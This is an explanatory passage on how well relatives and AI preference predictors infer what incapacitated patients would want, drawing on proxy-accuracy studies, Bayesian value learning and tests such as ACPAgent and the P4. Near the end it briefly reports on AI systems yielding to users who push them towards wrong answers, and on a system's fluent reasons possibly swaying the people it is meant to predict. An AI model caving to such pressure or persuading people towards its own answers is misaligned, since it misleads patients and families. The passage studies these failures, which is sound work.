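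Kappa can mislead too. Only five patients refused the drug, so kappa on the first question depends heavily on how many of those five the proxies identified. They identified one. If they had identified three, kappa would have risen from 0.18 to 0.48, but agreement only from 96 to 97 per cent. Bryant and colleagues call this the kappa paradox and prefer a statistic named AC1, which is less affected when most answers are the same. AC1 was 0.96, 0.87 and 0.63 on the first three questions, which they describe as fairly good to excellent agreement, and −0.01 on the fourth. But a proxy who always said yes to the drug would have an AC1 of about 0.97, so a high value does not show that proxies know the patient either.

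The last column of the table is more informative than either statistic. Patients with unusual wishes most need someone who knows them, and on the first three questions proxies failed to identify what most of these patients wanted. These results may overstate the problem for ordinary care, since few families have discussed joining a stroke trial. The patients were also 46 on average, much younger than most people who have strokes.

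The families in Frey and colleagues' study did better. Their predictions were right about 85 per cent of the time where more than two-thirds of patients wanted treatment, 70 per cent where more than two-thirds refused it, and 60 per cent where opinion was divided. The researchers then used signal detection analysis to separate a proxy's ability to tell which patients want treatment from the proxy's general readiness to say yes. Overall, families could tell better than chance, but on the divided scenarios only the group methods were clearly better than chance. With most methods, families also leaned towards treatment when in doubt. Voting was an exception, partly because the researchers counted a tied vote as a refusal.

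Relatives know something about what the particular person wants, but less than the headline percentages of agreement suggest, because much of that agreement comes from preferences that most people share.

### Answering for oneself

One common honest mistake is projection, in which proxies attribute their own preferences to the person they represent. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2020) draws on a model that distinguishes four questions a proxy might be answering: what the patient would choose, what the patient ought to choose, what the proxy would choose in the patient's place, and what suits the proxy. Under substituted judgment, the proxy should answer the first. The model predicts that proxies who know too little about the patient will answer the third instead, as Nancy Cruzan's physician did when he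 imagined himself in her state.

In *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?*, Nicholas, Langa and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with 1,466 American adults. Each read about three unconscious 85-year-olds in hospital with a sudden, severe illness, and said whether the patient's spouse should choose life-extending treatment or comfort care. One patient had dementia, one had dementia and was permanently bedridden, and one was bedridden with a healthy mind. The researchers randomly varied what the patient had written in advance, if anything. They also asked respondents what they would want for themselves.

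When a patient with dementia had left no clear wishes, 11 per cent of respondents who wanted only comfort care for themselves recommended life-extending treatment, compared with 51 per cent of those who wanted such treatment for themselves even if they could never live independently again. For patients without dementia, the figures were just under half and 92 per cent.

This shows that people's own wishes influence what they recommend. It cannot show that the recommendations were wrong, because the patients were invented and had left no wishes to compare them with. A person's own preference is also weak evidence of what people in general want. If 70 per cent of people want a treatment and partners' wishes are unrelated to each other, a proxy who always projects will be right 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and one who always gives the majority's answer will be right 70 per cent of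 the time. Projection works better between people who think alike, so Nicholas and colleagues advise choosing a proxy whose treatment preferences resemble one's own.

Projection is harder to excuse when the patient has left instructions. When a bedridden patient had asked in writing for life-extending treatment, 92 per cent of respondents said the spouse should choose it if the patient did not have dementia, but only about seven in ten said so if the patient did. For requests for comfort care, about nine in ten said the spouse should follow the request if the patient had dementia, compared with 77 per cent if the patient did not. Respondents seem to have applied their own view of which lives were worth prolonging. One said that three of their grandparents had had dementia and that they "wouldn't want to live like that". Among respondents who cited such personal experience, only 47 per cent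 said the spouse should follow a request for life-extending treatment from a patient with dementia, compared with 74 per cent of the rest.

In October 2026 Nicholas and another team published a larger experiment, with nearly 6,000 American adults, in *JAMA Network Open*. Pieters reports in *Study Finds Dementia Influences Decisions About Life-Sustaining Treatment* that when a patient with dementia had no directive, respondents recommended life-sustaining treatment in 15.6 per cent of scenarios. A directive requesting treatment raised this to 41.0 per cent, though respondents still went against it in most scenarios. For patients without dementia, the same request raised the figure from 38.9 to 66.3 per cent. Respondents who wanted life-sustaining treatment for themselves were again more likely to recommend it, according to Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining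 Care for Older Patients* (2026).

The vignettes left out how severe the dementia was and how likely the patient was to survive, so respondents had to fill in these details, and many may have imagined the worst. Some may also have understood what the patient wanted but deliberately overridden it, because they thought a healthy person's instruction should carry less weight once dementia has changed that person's life. The respondents also were not choosing for anyone they loved.

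Real couples can also err by favouring treatment more for each other than for themselves. Batteux and colleagues asked 12 older couples in England how good the odds of recovery would have to be before they accepted a burdensome treatment for themselves and for their partner. People accepted odds about nine percentage points lower for their partner. A proxy who projected their own preferences would have set the same threshold for both. In interviews, participants said they wanted to follow their partner's wishes but also to give the partner a better chance of living. The sample is small, but the result fits the lean towards treatment among the families Frey and colleagues studied.

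### Do relatives know when they are guessing?

An overconfident proxy is harder to correct than one who admits doubt. In Bryant and colleagues' study, proxies rated their certainty about the adaptive trial at 7.5 out of 10, but their answers matched the patient's only 49 per cent of the time. Their certainty was a little higher on the easier questions, where it reached 8.4.

Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, compared confidence with knowledge among 667 Swiss adults aged 50 and over whose partners had taken the same survey. More than 80 per cent thought they knew their partner's wishes "rather" or "very" well. Between 35 and 81 per cent gave the right answer, depending on the question.

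The lower end of that range is partly due to strict scoring. For 11 of the 14 questions, respondents chose among four grades of importance, and "important" counted as wrong if the partner had said "very important". On average, respondents matched their partner exactly on 5.1 of the 11 questions but got the general direction right on 8.6. Even so, about 42 per cent were wrong about whether their partner cared about choosing where to die, and 27 per cent were wrong about resuscitation.

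In the best result, 81.3 per cent of respondents correctly said whether their partner, if unlikely to regain capacity, would refuse all life-prolonging measures. But 94.6 per cent of the people in the survey would have refused, so always guessing refusal would have been more accurate. Part of the gap came from respondents who said they had no idea, which is a sensible answer for a proxy to give. Excluding them, about 91 per cent were right, still slightly below the result of always guessing refusal.

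On three questions about medical treatment, people who thought they knew their partner's wishes very well got about half a question more right than those who thought they knew them poorly. A doctor therefore has some reason to listen more closely to a confident spouse, but still has reason to ask how the spouse knows. The study may overstate what partners knew, because they could have conferred while filling in the questionnaire.

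### Who should decide, and how?

Some critics think researchers are studying the wrong question. *When Life Imitates Art* (2014) compares the experiments to *The Newlywed Game*, a television show in which couples guessed each other's answers, and argues that the experiments distract from how proxies really make decisions. A patient may want a daughter to decide because she is their daughter, whether or not she would predict their answers correctly.

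Frey and colleagues' other study supports this. They asked 618 people online and 50 older people recruited in retirement homes to rank six ways of making a decision for an incapacitated patient. A proxy the patient had chosen came first, followed by a family discussion and a family vote. A doctor, a proxy assigned by law and a statistical rule based on similar patients were the least popular. People gave nearly the same order whether they imagined being the patient or the relative. However, a ranking cannot show how much accuracy people would give up to have their preferred decision-maker.

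Many patients would rather have someone else decide. In *Older patients and intensive care*, 73.1 per cent of those surveyed preferred to delegate decisions about life-sustaining measures, and they named doctors and relatives equally often. The review *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* found that more than half of patients preferred a proxy to decide. This was especially common in Asian populations, while Western patients leaned more towards deciding for themselves or sharing the decision.

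People who delegate a decision may still want their own wishes followed. Someone may leave it to a son because they expect him to know what they want, and would be dismayed to learn that he was guessing. In research that asked patients more directly about the trade-off, they wanted to receive the treatments they would choose, to spare their families and to keep them involved. When these aims conflicted, most preferred a method that predicted their wishes more accurately to one that reduced their family's stress.

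Proxies do not always try to choose what the patient would have chosen. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for patients. Most welcomed the idea of a statistical prediction of the patient's preferences, but five said they would not use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests instead. If one of these five predicted the patient's preferences wrongly, the error would not explain their decision, since they had not based it on a prediction. Interviewees also tended to think that the proxy should determine how the decision is made, even though the patient bears the consequences.

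The strain on proxies also matters in itself. Clayton and colleagues cite research linking making decisions unprepared to depression, anxiety and symptoms of trauma, and Frey and colleagues note that the burden can last for months or years. According to Meier and colleagues, proxies suffer more distress and inner conflict when they know little about what the patient wanted. But being responsible for the decision may comfort some relatives, and in 2007 Shalowitz and colleagues found too few studies to say whether it did more good or harm overall. They also suspected that grief and stress make proxies less accurate at the bedside than in an experiment.

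Certainty protects relatives from some of this distress, so correcting their overconfidence can make it worse. A wife who is sure she is carrying out her husband's wishes may cope better than one who has just heard that proxies are wrong a third of the time. Sharing the decision might help, and Frey and colleagues found that families who decided together were no less accurate than a single proxy. Instead of asking for a prediction, a doctor can also ask about something specific, such as what the husband said when his own father was on a ventilator. His wife can answer that without being sure what he would choose now, and the doctor can judge how closely the two situations match.

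## How can wishes be inferred from what a person said and did?

When a wife recalls what her husband said about his father's ventilator, the doctor still has to judge how much this shows about what her husband would want now. Machine learning researchers study a more general form of this problem, called value learning, in which a machine has to infer what someone wants from what they say, do or leave behind. They developed their methods mainly for robots and software assistants whose users could object when something went wrong. A represented person cannot object, and some of the methods work better than others without that correction.

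### Weighing a piece of evidence

Most of these methods use Bayesian inference. They begin with several hypotheses about what the person wants and give each a probability. They then need a model of how someone with each wish would speak and act. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(*w* | *e*) = P(*e* | *w*) × P(*w*) / P(*e*)

Here *w* is a possible wish and *e* is a piece of evidence. P(*w*) is the probability of the wish before considering the evidence, and P(*w* | *e*) is its probability afterwards. P(*e* | *w*), the likelihood, is how probable the evidence would be if the person had that wish.

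With only two hypotheses, it is easier to work in odds. One multiplies the starting odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose doctors propose surgery for a mother who can no longer speak for herself, and at first she seems as likely to want to refuse it as to accept it. Her family then find a letter in which she told a friend that she had had enough of hospitals. If a woman who would refuse surgery is four times as likely to write such a letter as one who would accept it, the odds of refusal become 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. (This treats her wish as fixed, although people can come to want something else.)

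If people who have a particular wish and people who don't would make a remark equally often, the remark doesn't change the odds that the speaker had that wish, however strongly they put it. A remark about not wanting to be a burden is weak evidence because both groups would make it about equally often.

### From wishes to choices

To calculate a likelihood, researchers usually assume that people tend to choose what they prefer but sometimes choose something else. In the "noisily rational" model, the probability of choosing an option *a* rises exponentially with its value to the person, U(*a*):

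P(*a*) ∝ exp(βU(*a*))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by the total for all the options makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is very large they almost always choose the best.

Suppose the mother once turned down a hospital admission. If comfort matters most to her, staying at home is worth one unit more than going in. If living longer matters most, going in is worth one unit more. With β = 2, she would stay at home 88 per cent of the time in the first case and 12 per cent in the second, so her refusal is evidence of about 7.4 to 1 that comfort matters most to her. With β = 0.5, the ratio is only about 1.6 to 1. A decision she made in a panic should be given a lower β than one she made after a week's thought.

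Choices alone do not reveal β, because the formula contains only the product of β and U. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that assuming the wrong β amounts to rescaling the person's preferences. Someone with strong preferences who chooses erratically can therefore make the same choices as someone with mild preferences who chooses carefully.

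Economists have used this kind of model since the 1970s. In machine learning, it falls under inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two traditions. The largest real-world application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. A patient leaves far fewer decisions about ventilators from which to infer their wishes.

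Rawat and Rust also show that economics and machine learning interpret the same formula differently. In the economists' version, the person always makes the best choice, and their choices look random only because the observer cannot see all their reasons. The first Bayesian version in machine learning treated the randomness as error. If the mother cancelled an appointment she seemed to want, the formula fits whether she had a reason nobody wrote down or made a mistake.

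*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extends the model beyond obvious decisions by treating almost anything a person does as a choice from a set of options. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so they must have preferred stopping it to whatever it was about to do. But an observer who is wrong about which options the person had will misread the choice. The Swiss survey left out comfort care, so a yes to resuscitation there is weaker evidence than a yes from someone who had turned comfort care down.

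Language is harder to model than action. Using the mother's letter as evidence requires estimating how likely she would be to write those words if she wanted to refuse surgery. *QuickLAP* (2025), a method that learns from a user's words and actions together, treats modelling free-form speech directly as infeasible. It instead uses a language model to infer which features of the task a remark concerns and how the user wants them to change.

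Other recent systems get the likelihoods from a language model. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), the model proposes hypotheses about someone's preferences and estimates how probable their actions would be under each. The system then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each hypothesis is. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a method in which the model role-plays the user under each candidate goal, adding and dropping goals as the conversation continues. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) applies a similar idea to a robot that must infer what its human partner is trying to build.

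For the mother's letter, such a system would play her once as a woman who wants to refuse surgery and once as a woman who wants it, and compare how likely each would be to write those words. Her family could then see the estimate and dispute it. But a language model's idea of how such a woman writes comes largely from other people's writing, and it may misjudge someone who joked about death all her life. When a robot wrongly guesses what someone is cooking or building, the mistake soon becomes obvious, whereas a wrong guess about the mother might never come to light. (How well AI systems predict patients' choices is a separate question.)

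### Wish or mistake?

Suppose a man with kidney failure, who can no longer speak for himself, used to miss a third of his dialysis sessions. The missed sessions could mean that he was giving up on treatment, or that he wanted it but was too depressed or forgetful to go.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is general. They describe a person using a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and errors. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because one can always choose a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the person wants. So even an observer who knew what the man would do in every situation could not rule out any account of what he wanted.

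Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could generate an explanation, and found that preferring simplicity does not help. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd. In one, the man wants nothing at all and just behaves as he does. In another, he is perfectly rational and wants exactly what he did, including every missed session. In a third, he wants the opposite of everything he did and gets every choice wrong. Reversing both his wants and his competence in any sensible explanation also produces another explanation that is about as simple.

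The claim that sensible explanations of a person's behavior are more complex than absurd ones is a conjecture. The argument for it is that human biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what someone wants would have to separate out every effect of this kind.

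Separating wishes from mistakes requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as an error. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. Everyone relies on them, and people often agree about each other's motives, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that people share many of the same assumptions. The theorem therefore does not rule out inferring what someone wants, but it means that the inference depends on assumptions that others can dispute.

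The noisily rational model is itself such an assumption, because it treats errors as random. If depression kept the man from his sessions every winter, each absence would raise the model's estimate of the probability that he did not want dialysis. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarises later proofs that a wrong model of behaviour almost always leads to a wrong account of what the person wants. In some settings, even a tiny error in the model can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in that account.

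Schwarzer and colleagues try to avoid choosing a model. They train a system on examples of behaviour by people or machines whose goals are already known, so that it learns the link between behaviour and goals directly. The system did almost as well as possible on an existing test with flawed behaviour, but it works only on behaviour of the same kind as its training examples. Using it for the dialysis patient would require records of similar patients who missed sessions and whose real wishes were known. The obvious way to learn those patients' wishes is to ask them, which assumes that their answers are sincere and well informed.

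Recorded reasons also help to explain what a person did. A man who missed dialysis sessions and told a nurse that he had had enough was probably refusing treatment, while one who complained about the two-hour bus journey may have wanted a lift. This assumes that the men meant what they said, which most people would accept. If no reasons were recorded, relatives who disagree about whether a man was refusing treatment or was simply ill cannot settle it by counting more missed sessions. An AI that gives them a probability has already made an assumption about which absences didn't reflect his wishes, and they need to know what that assumption was.

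### An instruction in its context

The evidence can be ambiguous even when the person makes no mistakes. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) points out that several sets of wishes may lead to the same behaviour in familiar circumstances but to different behaviour in new ones. Written instructions can also be ambiguous in new circumstances, as in the case of the man with lung disease who needed a ventilator for an allergic reaction.

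Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, studied this problem in robots. An engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a goal that works well on her test map, which contains no lava, and the robot then meets lava in use. A robot that takes her goal literally may drive straight through it, because she never wrote that it should not. The proposed method instead treats the written goal as evidence of what Alice wants. On the test map, a goal that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour as one that ignored it, so her silence about lava reveals nothing about whether she minds it. The formula is the noisily rational model again, applied to the act of writing:

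P(written goal | true wish, original setting) ∝ exp(β × value)

The "value" is how good the resulting behaviour would be in the original setting, judged by what the writer truly wanted.

Suppose a woman wrote "no ventilator" with permanent coma in mind, and now has pneumonia that doctors expect to cure with a few days on a ventilator. She may have objected to ventilators in all circumstances, or only to being kept alive with no hope of waking. Both wishes would lead her to refuse a ventilator in a permanent coma, so she would have written the same words either way and the likelihood ratio is 1. If those who knew her put the chance of a blanket objection at 30 per cent before reading the document, they should still put it at 30 per cent afterwards.

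The answer changes if she was also thinking of curable illnesses when she wrote "no ventilator". If she objected only to hopeless treatment, she would then probably have made an exception for them. If a blanket objection would have made her nine times as likely to write "no ventilator" without exceptions, the probability that she had one rises from 30 to 79 per cent. Mr H's repeated refusals are strong evidence partly because he had probably considered more than one way of ending up on a ventilator.

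The calculation depends on what the writer had in mind, which the method assumes is known. The date of the form, its wording and her diagnosis at the time can help to establish this. But a relative who wants to set a refusal aside can always say that the writer was thinking of something else, so that claim needs separate evidence.

In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that their robot entered lava less often than one that followed the written goal literally, because it planned for the worst case among the goals that Alice might plausibly have meant. This made it too cautious, so it would also avoid a pot of gold if she had never mentioned gold. In medicine, caution does not clearly favour either giving or withholding treatment. If the woman with pneumonia objected only to hopeless treatment, she could die without the ventilator when she would have wanted to live. If she objected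 to ventilators altogether, using one for even a few days is what she tried to prevent. The ventilator can at least be switched off later, which is a reason to try it when her meaning is unclear, but not when she plainly considered such a case and refused. The researchers expected that robots would need to ask their designers follow-up questions, but nobody can ask this woman what she meant.

### When nobody can answer questions

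*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced what researchers now call assistance games. In these games, a person and a robot both aim to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows them. The robot therefore has a reason to watch, ask and accept correction, and the person has a reason to teach it.

In the paper's example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A number θ between 0 and 1 represents how much the person prefers paperclips to staples. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If the person makes two staples, the robot infers that θ is below one-third, takes the average of the remaining values, which is one-sixth, and makes 90 staples. In this second stage, which the paper calls the deployment phase, the robot acts alone and receives no more evidence,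 so the best it can do is act on the average of the values of θ that are still possible.

An AI that represents someone who has died or permanently lost capacity starts in the deployment phase, when the person can no longer teach it. There may never have been a learning phase, because the person was living their life rather than teaching a machine, and ordinary behaviour is less informative than teaching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the two in simulations with 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences. A demonstrator who did what was best for themselves went straight to the best place on the map and stayed there, so the robot learned where that was but little else. A demonstrator who was trying to teach also visited other good places, and the robot then served the demonstrator better. An advance directive is the closest most people come to teaching in this sense, because they write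 it for whoever will later have to decide.

*AssistanceZero* (2025) extends assistance games to larger problems, but its assistant also starts out uncertain about the goal and learns it by interacting with the person. When the person is silent, relatives and staff are the people most able to respond. If a system treats a daughter's approval as a substitute for her mother's feedback, it will learn what the daughter wants. The daughter's memories of her mother are useful evidence, but her satisfaction with an answer does not show that her mother would have agreed.

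### What a person leaves behind

A person who cannot speak has usually left a home, a bank account and a drawer full of papers. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, showed how a machine could use such things as evidence. People arrange their surroundings to suit themselves, so the present state of a place partly reflects what they wanted. The researchers' algorithm considers the different histories that could have produced that state, and works out which wishes would have made it likely:

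P(state | wish) = Σ P(history, state | wish)

The sum includes every history that ends in the observed state. In one simulated room, Alice tells a robot to go to a door but forgets to mention a fragile vase in the way. She has been walking around the room and the vase is still intact, so the robot infers that she took care to avoid it and does the same. In another test, a basket that was empty at the start holds two apples, and the robot picks more apples without any instruction.

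An intact vase is evidence of Alice's wishes only if she could easily have broken it. When the researchers placed the vase far from her route, the robot learned nothing about it and broke it. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), a follow-up that uses neural networks, reports the same behaviour. Similarly, a will that has stayed the same for twenty years is good evidence of what a woman wanted if she reviewed it with her lawyer every year, but poor evidence if she had forgotten it existed.

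The longer Alice has lived with the vase without breaking it, the more likely she is to care about it. But if she picked only two apples in a long period, she probably wasn't very interested in apples. Shah and colleagues found that when their algorithm assumed too long a period, it still inferred what to avoid but became worse at inferring what Alice wanted done.

Real homes are much more complicated than these simulations, in which the algorithm knew exactly how every action changed the room. Several people may have arranged a home, and a son who clears his mother's flat after her stroke changes the evidence about her wishes. The method also tends to favour leaving things as they are, because it assumes that the person made them that way on purpose. But a woman who never sold her house may have wanted to die there, or may never have got round to selling it.

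### A son with something to gain

Much of the evidence about a represented person comes from people who may benefit from the decision. Consider again the mother whose letter put the odds of refusing surgery at 4 to 1. Her son now says that she would refuse. Suppose an honest son would say this with probability 0.75 if she would refuse and 0.25 if she would accept, because honest relatives make mistakes too. His statement then counts 3 to 1, which raises the odds to 12 to 1, or 92 per cent. (This is generous. A proxy who was right 68 per cent of the time, whatever the patient wanted, would count only about 2 to 1.)

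But suppose the son gains if she refuses, perhaps because he will inherit more, and there is a probability of 0.8 that he would say she would refuse regardless of the truth. Only in the remaining 0.2 does he report honestly. The probability that he says "she would refuse" is then:

- if she would refuse: 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.95
- if she would accept: 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85

The probability that he would say this is now 0.95 if he would refuse and 0.85 if he would not, a ratio of about 1.12 to 1. His statement therefore raises the odds of refusal only from 4 to 1 to about 4.5 to 1, a probability of 82 per cent.

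If he had instead said that she would want the surgery, he would have been speaking against his own interest. In this model he would say that only if he were reporting honestly, so his statement would have its full weight of 3 to 1 in favour of surgery.

| The son's statement | Weight of his statement | Probability that she would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| None (letter only) | – | 80% |
| She would refuse, and he gains nothing by it | 3 to 1 for refusal | 92% |
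| She would refuse, and he gains by it | 1.12 to 1 for refusal | 82% |
| She would accept, although he gains by refusal | 3 to 1 for acceptance | 57% |

Even a modest chance of bias makes a large difference. If the probability that the son would say it whether or not it was true were 0.2 instead of 0.8, his word would count 2 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. Repeating it more forcefully would add little, since a biased son would do that too.

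Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the letter and the son's statement are independent once we know what the mother wanted. If he had read the letter and was only repeating it, his statement would add nothing and the probability would stay at 80 per cent. If he had pressed her to write it, the letter's ratio would be lower than 4 to 1. The calculation also assumes that his bias does not depend on her wish, and that the doctor has correctly identified which outcome benefits him.

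People seem to reason in roughly this way. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites research in which a Bayesian model of an adviser's motives best explained how much people relied on the advice. An AI could also be too suspicious and ignore relatives who are right. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) describes a test for both failures in which users push an AI towards a wrong answer in some cases and the right one in others. An AI that gives way equally often in both is not telling good evidence from bad.

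Nobody can measure the 0.8 for a particular son, so a doctor or an AI would have to estimate it from what he stands to gain and how he has behaved. The figure can be high even if he isn't lying, because a son who has sincerely talked himself into the convenient answer would say the same thing whatever his mother wanted. His statement would then be no better evidence than a lie. A neighbour with no stake in the outcome might know the mother less well and still be more useful. If the neighbour were twice as likely to make the statement when it was true as when it was false, it would raise the probability from the letter's 80 per cent to 89.

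## Can an AI predict the person's choices better than relatives do?

A preference predictor is a system that estimates which treatment a person would choose. In the largest test so far, three such systems predicted whether people would want resuscitation more accurately than those people's partners did. But relatives are right only about 68 per cent of the time, and a rule that always gives the most common answer is often as accurate. None of the tests involved patients who had lost the capacity to make decisions.

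### Three ways to build a predictor

The oldest design relies on data about other people. Shalowitz and colleagues proposed it in 2007, and Rid and Wendler (2014) worked it out in detail in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, calling it a patient preference predictor, or PPP. A representative sample of adults would answer 110 to 130 questions about their background, health, values, experience of illness and goals for care. They would also say whether they would want treatment in 10 to 20 scenarios in which they could not decide for themselves. Researchers would then fit a statistical model of how these choices vary with people's characteristics, and use it to estimate what a particular patient would want.

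Each scenario specifies the patient's level of impairment, the burden of treatment, and the likelihood and duration of each possible outcome. Rid and Wendler chose these features because research suggests that they influence people's choices more than the name of the procedure does. But a doctor may be unsure whether a patient's impairment counts as moderate or severe, and the family would have to supply some of the other details. A son who is asked how religious his mother is may describe his own faith, and the estimate would then include his projection. This is less likely to happen with age and sex.

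Nobody had built a patient preference predictor (PPP) when Rid and Wendler argued that one should predict patients' choices better than proxies do. They cited a study of 401 people in which the average person's preferences predicted patients' choices as accurately as the patients' chosen proxies did. Shalowitz and colleagues had found much the same when they applied one common view about life-saving treatment to 47 scenarios. Rid and Wendler reasoned that a model that also used the patient's own characteristics should be more accurate still.

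The second design uses the person's own words. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state who left no advance directive. Her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A PPP might find that most young women like her would refuse it, even if S would have wanted it. The proposed alternative, the P4, would be a large language model fine-tuned, or trained further, on S's emails, social media posts and medical records. Developers could give the medical records more weight than her shopping history by training the model on them more often.

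The P4 could also learn from questionnaires that a person fills in while capable, or from relatives' answers after the person loses capacity. Using relatives' answers would bring their errors back in, and in S's case her husband and parents would give the model contradictory answers. The early evidence for the P4 came from language models that were fine-tuned on philosophers' work and imitated their style and arguments. But imitating how S writes is much easier than working out whether she would want a feeding tube, which her emails probably never mention. In April 2026 the full system was still unfinished and formally untested, according to *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026).

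In the third design, the person decides a series of invented cases while still capable, and a language model receives these decisions in its prompt. The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a project of this kind, which uses structured scenarios to learn how someone's priorities shift between, say, comfort and a longer life. This design needs no archive of emails, and the person can correct it, but it can't help someone who never answered the questions.

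### Predicting resuscitation choices

In the largest test, *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke and colleagues (2025) trained three models on survey answers from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European study of health and ageing. The models predicted whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One used only demographic data, another used information that a hospital record would probably contain, and the third used richer information about the person's preferences. The researchers split the data into five parts and tested each model on people whose data had not been used to train it. The highest accuracy was 70.6 per cent, and all three models were more accurate than the participants' partners.

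How impressive this accuracy is depends on how many people wanted resuscitation. Meier and colleagues studied 667 respondents with partners from the same Swiss survey, and 63.3 per cent wanted it. If the proportion was similar in the larger sample, always predicting yes would have been right about 63 per cent of the time, and the best model's use of information about the individual added about seven points. Partners could also answer "don't know", while the models always made a choice. If the comparison counted those answers as errors, they account for part of the models' lead.

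The survey also asked people whether they would want resuscitation in their current state of health. If a healthy woman says yes, that is little evidence of what she would want after a severe stroke. Meier and colleagues also found that people who overestimate how often resuscitation works are more likely to want it, so an accurate model would reproduce choices that some people might change if they knew the odds.

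Sim, Foong and colleagues (2026), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, tested the third design with 15 people aged 41 to 68. Their prototype, ACPAgent, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants picked the activities and goals of care that mattered to them and rated how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then worked through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life while relatives disagree. In each scenario, they decided whether they would want CPR, then saw ACPAgent's decision and reasons and said whether they agreed. The prompt for the next scenario included their response.

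Participants agreed with ACPAgent in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7 per cent. In nine of those 65 cases, they had chosen the opposite before they saw its answer. ACPAgent matched their original choices in 56 cases, or 74.7 per cent.

The lower figure is the better one to compare with relatives' accuracy, because in experiments with relatives the patient and the proxy answer separately. A participant who switched after reading ACPAgent's reasons may have noticed something they had overlooked, or may have been swayed by a fluent argument, so agreement measured after reading the reasons depends partly on how persuasive the system is. An unconscious patient cannot read those reasons, so the prediction has to match what the patient would have chosen without the system's help.

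Much of the 74.7 per cent match rate reflects preferences that most of the group shared. Twelve of the 15 wanted CPR in the infection scenario, and 12 refused it in the last weeks of life. Predicting the group's most common answer to each scenario would have matched 53 of the 75 choices, only three fewer than ACPAgent did, though nobody could have known beforehand which answers would be most common. The feedback between scenarios made no obvious difference. ACPAgent matched 12 people in the first scenario, eight in the third and 12 in the last. With 15 participants, these counts are too small to show whether it was learning.

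Sim and colleagues did not test human proxies, so their results do not show whether ACPAgent predicts better than a participant's relatives would.

### Do a few examples reveal an individual's preferences?

Some researchers have used simulated patients, who cost less to study and raise no privacy concerns. Nolan, Balch and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating Patient Values in Large Language Model Recommendations*, studied how language models could use a patient's values to recommend treatment in simulated cases. Such a study can test whether a recommendation fits the patient's recorded values, but not whether it correctly predicts the patient's choice, because an invented patient has no wishes beyond what the researchers wrote.

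Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues studied choices closer to real ones in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* They generated 50 synthetic patients from the answers of people who had had cancer. Each patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, limits on health and cost to the patient. Given five of a patient's choices, GPT-4 was right 53 per cent of the time, little better than tossing a coin. Given ten, it was right 64 per cent of the time, and given 28, it correctly predicted 70.5 per cent of the other 20.

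In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, presented in May 2026, the same team (Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues) got better results from fewer examples, using 605 synthetic kidney patients. The patients chose between kidneys that differed in how long they would work well, how long they would work poorly and how soon the transplant could happen. GPT-4 was right 75.5 per cent of the time after seeing one earlier choice and 80.0 per cent after seeing five. Its high score after one example suggests that it relied mostly on what nearly everyone wants, such as a kidney that works for longer. A formula much like the noisily rational model also generated these patients' choices, so they contain random noise but no effects of misunderstanding or despair.

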